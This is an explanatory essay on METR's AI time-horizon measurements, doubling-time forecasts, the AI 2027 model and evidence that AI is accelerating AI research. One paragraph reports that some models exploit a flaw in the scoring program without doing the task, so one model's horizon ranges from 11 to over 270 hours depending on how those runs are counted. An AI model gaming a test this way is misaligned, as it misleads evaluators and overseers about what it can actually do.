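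In January 2026, METR (2026) published a second version with 228 tasks. The first five rows below come from it. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), and the figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
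| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

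The doubling time depends on where the line starts:

| Models included | Tasks | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | First version | 207 days | 166 to 240 days |
| 2019 to 2025 | Second version, with old figures for the earliest models | 196 days | not given |
| 2023 to 2025 | Second version | 131 days | 107 to 161 days |
| 2024 to 2025 | Second version | 89 days | not given |

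### How good are the data?

When METR changed its set of tasks, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks are better, but it had no strict rule for choosing them, so this is a mild form of the selection problem that Lanier found in Kurzweil's charts. METR publishes the results for each task, so doubters can at least check its choice.

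The data are weakest for the longest tasks, which matter most for today's models. The second version has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of them. According to Metavert, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it.

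On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent horizons. The correction lowered some of them by about 20%, which is less than a third of a doubling and moves a forecast by only a month or two. Cheating causes a much larger error. Some models exploit a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task, and METR has to decide how to count those runs. In June 2026, it got a horizon of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on that decision. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest. That is more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling.

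Critics also question METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that METR timed a small, biased sample of people from its own circles. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in these times could matter. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally moves the line up or down without tilting it. An error that grows with task length could also make the doubling time wrong. This could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but the published data don't allow a test of this.

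*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found an error of the kind that tilts the trend line. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so a small improvement can raise a model's horizon from two minutes to 30. Leading models passed through that range between 2023 and early 2025, which probably makes progress in those years look faster than it was. But the error can't explain the growth since then. The horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to twelve for Opus 4.6 in less than a year, doubling about every 96 days.

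### Do the tasks resemble real work?

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that checks the answer, which most jobs lack. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for "messiness", based on features such as a changing environment or a lack of feedback, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Progress was about as fast on the messier half, which supports the trend's rate of growth more than its estimates of how long a task models can complete.

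The people in the study also lacked employees' background knowledge. On a small set of METR's own programming problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A two-hour task in METR's data might therefore take an experienced employee only ten or twenty minutes. AI-written code can also pass an automatic test without being usable. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a news summary, reports that project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a standard programming test.

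Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, objects to the 50% success rate in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, since an employee who failed half the time would not keep the job. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate. On METR's tasks, requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore delays a forecast by less than a year and a half, even at the slow rate of one doubling every seven months.

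Data from inside the AI companies suggest that reliability is a bigger problem in practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in its November 2026 update, gives the share of real research tasks that its agents completed alone, sorted by how long each would have taken a person. Applying METR's formula to those percentages, with each group of tasks placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives a rough time horizon for real work:

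| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon is about a seventh of the 16 hours that METR measured for Mythos Preview in the spring. We would expect a gap of that size from METR's comparison of contractors with maintainers. The 50% horizon also grew almost as fast as METR's trend. The 80% horizon hardly moved, because the agents improved too little on short tasks, relative to long ones, to raise both horizons at the same rate. The 80% estimates in the last row are much less certain, since they extend the curve far below the two-hour tasks used to fit it.

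In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses the 80% success level and more detailed data. He puts the horizon for real work at 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for badly specified tasks, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times higher. Naam accepts that exponential growth would soon close even a hundredfold gap, since that takes only seven doublings. More importantly, he claims that the real horizon is growing much more slowly than the forecasts, so the gap is widening. The table supports him at 80% success but not at 50%.

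Both results are uncertain because employees choose which tasks to give the agents. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) notes that staff may have changed which ones they assign as the models improved. If they now assign harder work, the figures understate progress. Success rates also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models, so a different mix of work would give a different average.

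METR has begun to test less tidy work itself. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, includes longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker where the work requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

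### How far the choice of rate moves the forecast

Kwa and colleagues asked when AI would be able to do a task that takes a person a month, or 167 working hours. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, which would have to double 3.8 times to reach a month and 7.4 times to reach a working year, about 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | One-month tasks | One-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
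| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 7 months | April 2028 | May 2030 |

The choice of rate moves the first date by 15 months and the second by two and a half years. The starting point is also uncertain. At four months per doubling, the interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 puts the date for one-month tasks anywhere from July 2026 to October 2027. These errors are small compared with those in Kurzweil's dates, mainly because the forecasts look only a few years ahead. The forecasts also assume a constant rate, and the 89-day figure comes from just two years of models.

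The seven-month doubling rate has already produced one forecast that was too low. At that rate, the horizon would have grown from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025 to about three hours a year later, but Opus 4.6 reached twelve. Even the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval, five hours, is above the forecast. By November 2026, MIT Technology Review was describing the trend as a doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America.

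Faster growth may not last. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes part of it to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Companies could expand this training quickly while it used little of their computing power. The author expects progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a large share of their spending. Kwa and colleagues also thought that limits on computing power could slow the trend, and that AI systems able to do AI research could speed it up.

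### The AI 2027 model

In *AI 2027* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues described how AI might automate its own development within a few years. A separate forecast estimated when the first "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the work of a company's best programmers faster and more cheaply, would arrive. One of its two models extended the trend in METR's time horizon to the length such a coder would need, with the added assumption that AI would speed up research along the way.

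The model allowed for ordinary exponential growth, but gave a large share of the probability to a faster curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, the whole endless series of doublings, including the first, takes a finite time:

d(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10d

With a first doubling of four and a half months, the horizon in the AI 2027 model becomes infinite after 45 months. It grows in proportion to 1/(T − t)^6.6, where T is the final date. This is hyperbolic growth, the type that von Foerster fitted to world population. Kurzweil's double exponential also has a shrinking doubling time, but it shrinks by a fixed percentage each year and so never reaches zero. In the AI 2027 model, the doubling time shrinks with every doubling, so it falls faster and faster and reaches zero at T.

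An infinite time horizon is less absurd than an infinite population. A system has an infinite horizon if its success rate never falls below 50%, however long the task, and a machine as capable as people at everything might meet that condition. But this doesn't show when the curve starts to bend. METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. The faster growth since 2024 could be the start of a bend or a single change in the growth rate. Nagy and colleagues found the same ambiguity in the history of computing.

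The blogger titotal, a physicist, criticized the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), mainly objecting that neither the data nor the theory gave much support to the faster curve, which largely determined the result. If the first doubling time is fixed, that curve reaches infinity on the same date whether today's AI can do one-hour tasks or one-second tasks. The forecast therefore depended very little on the measurement it was supposed to extend. titotal also showed that the model's assumptions about AI speeding up research fitted the past badly, and that a curve the team had shown publicly was not the one in the model.

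Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted several of these points and corrected the model. He defended the faster curve by arguing that each increase in task length may require fewer new skills than the last. For example, an AI that has learned to plan a month's work may need to learn little more to plan two months' work. That is plausible, but the 10% figure doesn't follow from it and remained a judgement.

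In December 2025, the AI 2027 team replaced the model with one that predicted full automation of coding about three years later. In April 2026, they moved their own estimates about a year and a half earlier, after METR's horizons had grown faster than they expected. When they graded the original scenario in early 2026, they found that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Kurzweil has kept his dates even though his computing curve changed shape. The AI 2027 team's revisions make their dates less impressive as predictions but show that new evidence can change the forecast.

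How accurate the forecast looks depends on when we check it. The faster curve predicted that by the end of 2025, AI would complete tasks that take people four hours, with 80% success. In August 2025, readers in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compared this with GPT-5's 25 minutes, and one called the gap strong evidence against the forecasting model. No AI model closed the gap that year, but Naam puts Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, only a few months late. For November 2026, however, the original scenario predicted that AI would do tasks that take people months, while the benchmark estimates Naam cites imply less than ten hours at the same success rate.

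### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR has tried to measure, at one company, the kind of feedback that Kurzweil had to assume. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of Epoch AI's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. According to Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR also thought new staff, new data or a single breakthrough could have started the acceleration but not kept it going. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

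We can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's fast progress was catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding about training, since companies also spend money on experiments, data and staff, but it means that less of the acceleration can be attributed to AI.

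Anthropic's employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Even if they were right, the company as a whole progressed only about twice as fast. That would happen if AI made slightly more than half of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, which is Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress, so the employees more likely overestimated their productivity gains. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

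OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller effect. Its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of Epoch AI's index. That is 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the field since late 2024, but far from double. OpenAI's researchers clearly value the agents. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day in October, and in a survey, researchers typically said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the agents for three months. But they credited people with most of the main ideas behind the company's latest models.

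A public test gave a weaker result. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each 1% improvement costs about $2,500 of human work. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each trying to beat a record from March 2026. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, improved on it by about 1% and 1.5%. People had already made the program more than 20 times faster, so few easy gains remained. Companies also have stronger models in-house.

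The evidence makes it likely that AI is speeding up AI research, but the evidence that this effect will keep growing is much weaker. If AI doubles the rate of progress once, growth is still exponential, with half the doubling time. A runaway process requires each improvement in AI to speed up research enough that the next one comes sooner, even as discoveries become harder to make.

### Forecasts that were too low

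Cautious forecasters have recently made large errors too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes the forecasts she made in January for 2026. At the time, the best measured horizon was about five hours, and the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, and she found her forecasts for software "much too conservative".

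Ryan Greenblatt (2025) had thought that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. They were still far short of that, and he concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress was somewhat, but not much, faster than its historical rate. Horizons reached eight hours about six months later. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt then expected AI to speed up research by only 15% to 30% in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic is 100%, and the low end of its range, 30%, equals the top of Greenblatt's.

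These people knew the data well and had no wish to dismiss AI. They mostly went wrong by assuming that an established rate would continue, which was the safer method in Farmer and Lafond's tests of older technologies. AI 2027 predicted faster progress in 2025 than actually occurred. Recent forecasts have thus both underestimated and overestimated progress, so a forecaster can't correct for these errors by always choosing the earlier or the later date.

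### From task length to society

METR's trend is better founded than Kurzweil's charts in several ways. It tracks a defined quantity, has error ranges, and comes with data that outsiders have used to find faults. METR has published its corrections, and the forecasts are short-term enough to be proved wrong within a year or two.

The unit of measurement is still open to dispute. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has equal steps, like the degrees on a thermometer. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may be a larger or smaller improvement than going from 100 hours to 200. If so, a straight line on METR's chart shows exponential growth in task length but doesn't establish that ability is growing exponentially.

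Forecasters also have to choose a threshold, as Kurzweil did. Kwa and colleagues chose one month partly because new employees need about that long to learn enough about a company to become useful. This is a better reason than Kurzweil gave for a billionfold increase, but it's still an analogy, and an imperfect one because new employees spend that month learning from coworkers, whom METR's tasks don't involve.

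METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), where it pointed out that AI could not reliably do even the work of a remote assistant, and that nobody knew what effects rapid progress on its tasks would have on the world. METR still says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, because most jobs depend on background knowledge, other people and goals that a program can't score. Forecasters now have several years of data on the length of the tasks AI can complete, but no comparable data linking that length to employment, scientific discovery or economic growth. Any date they give for a transformed society therefore still depends mostly on their judgement.
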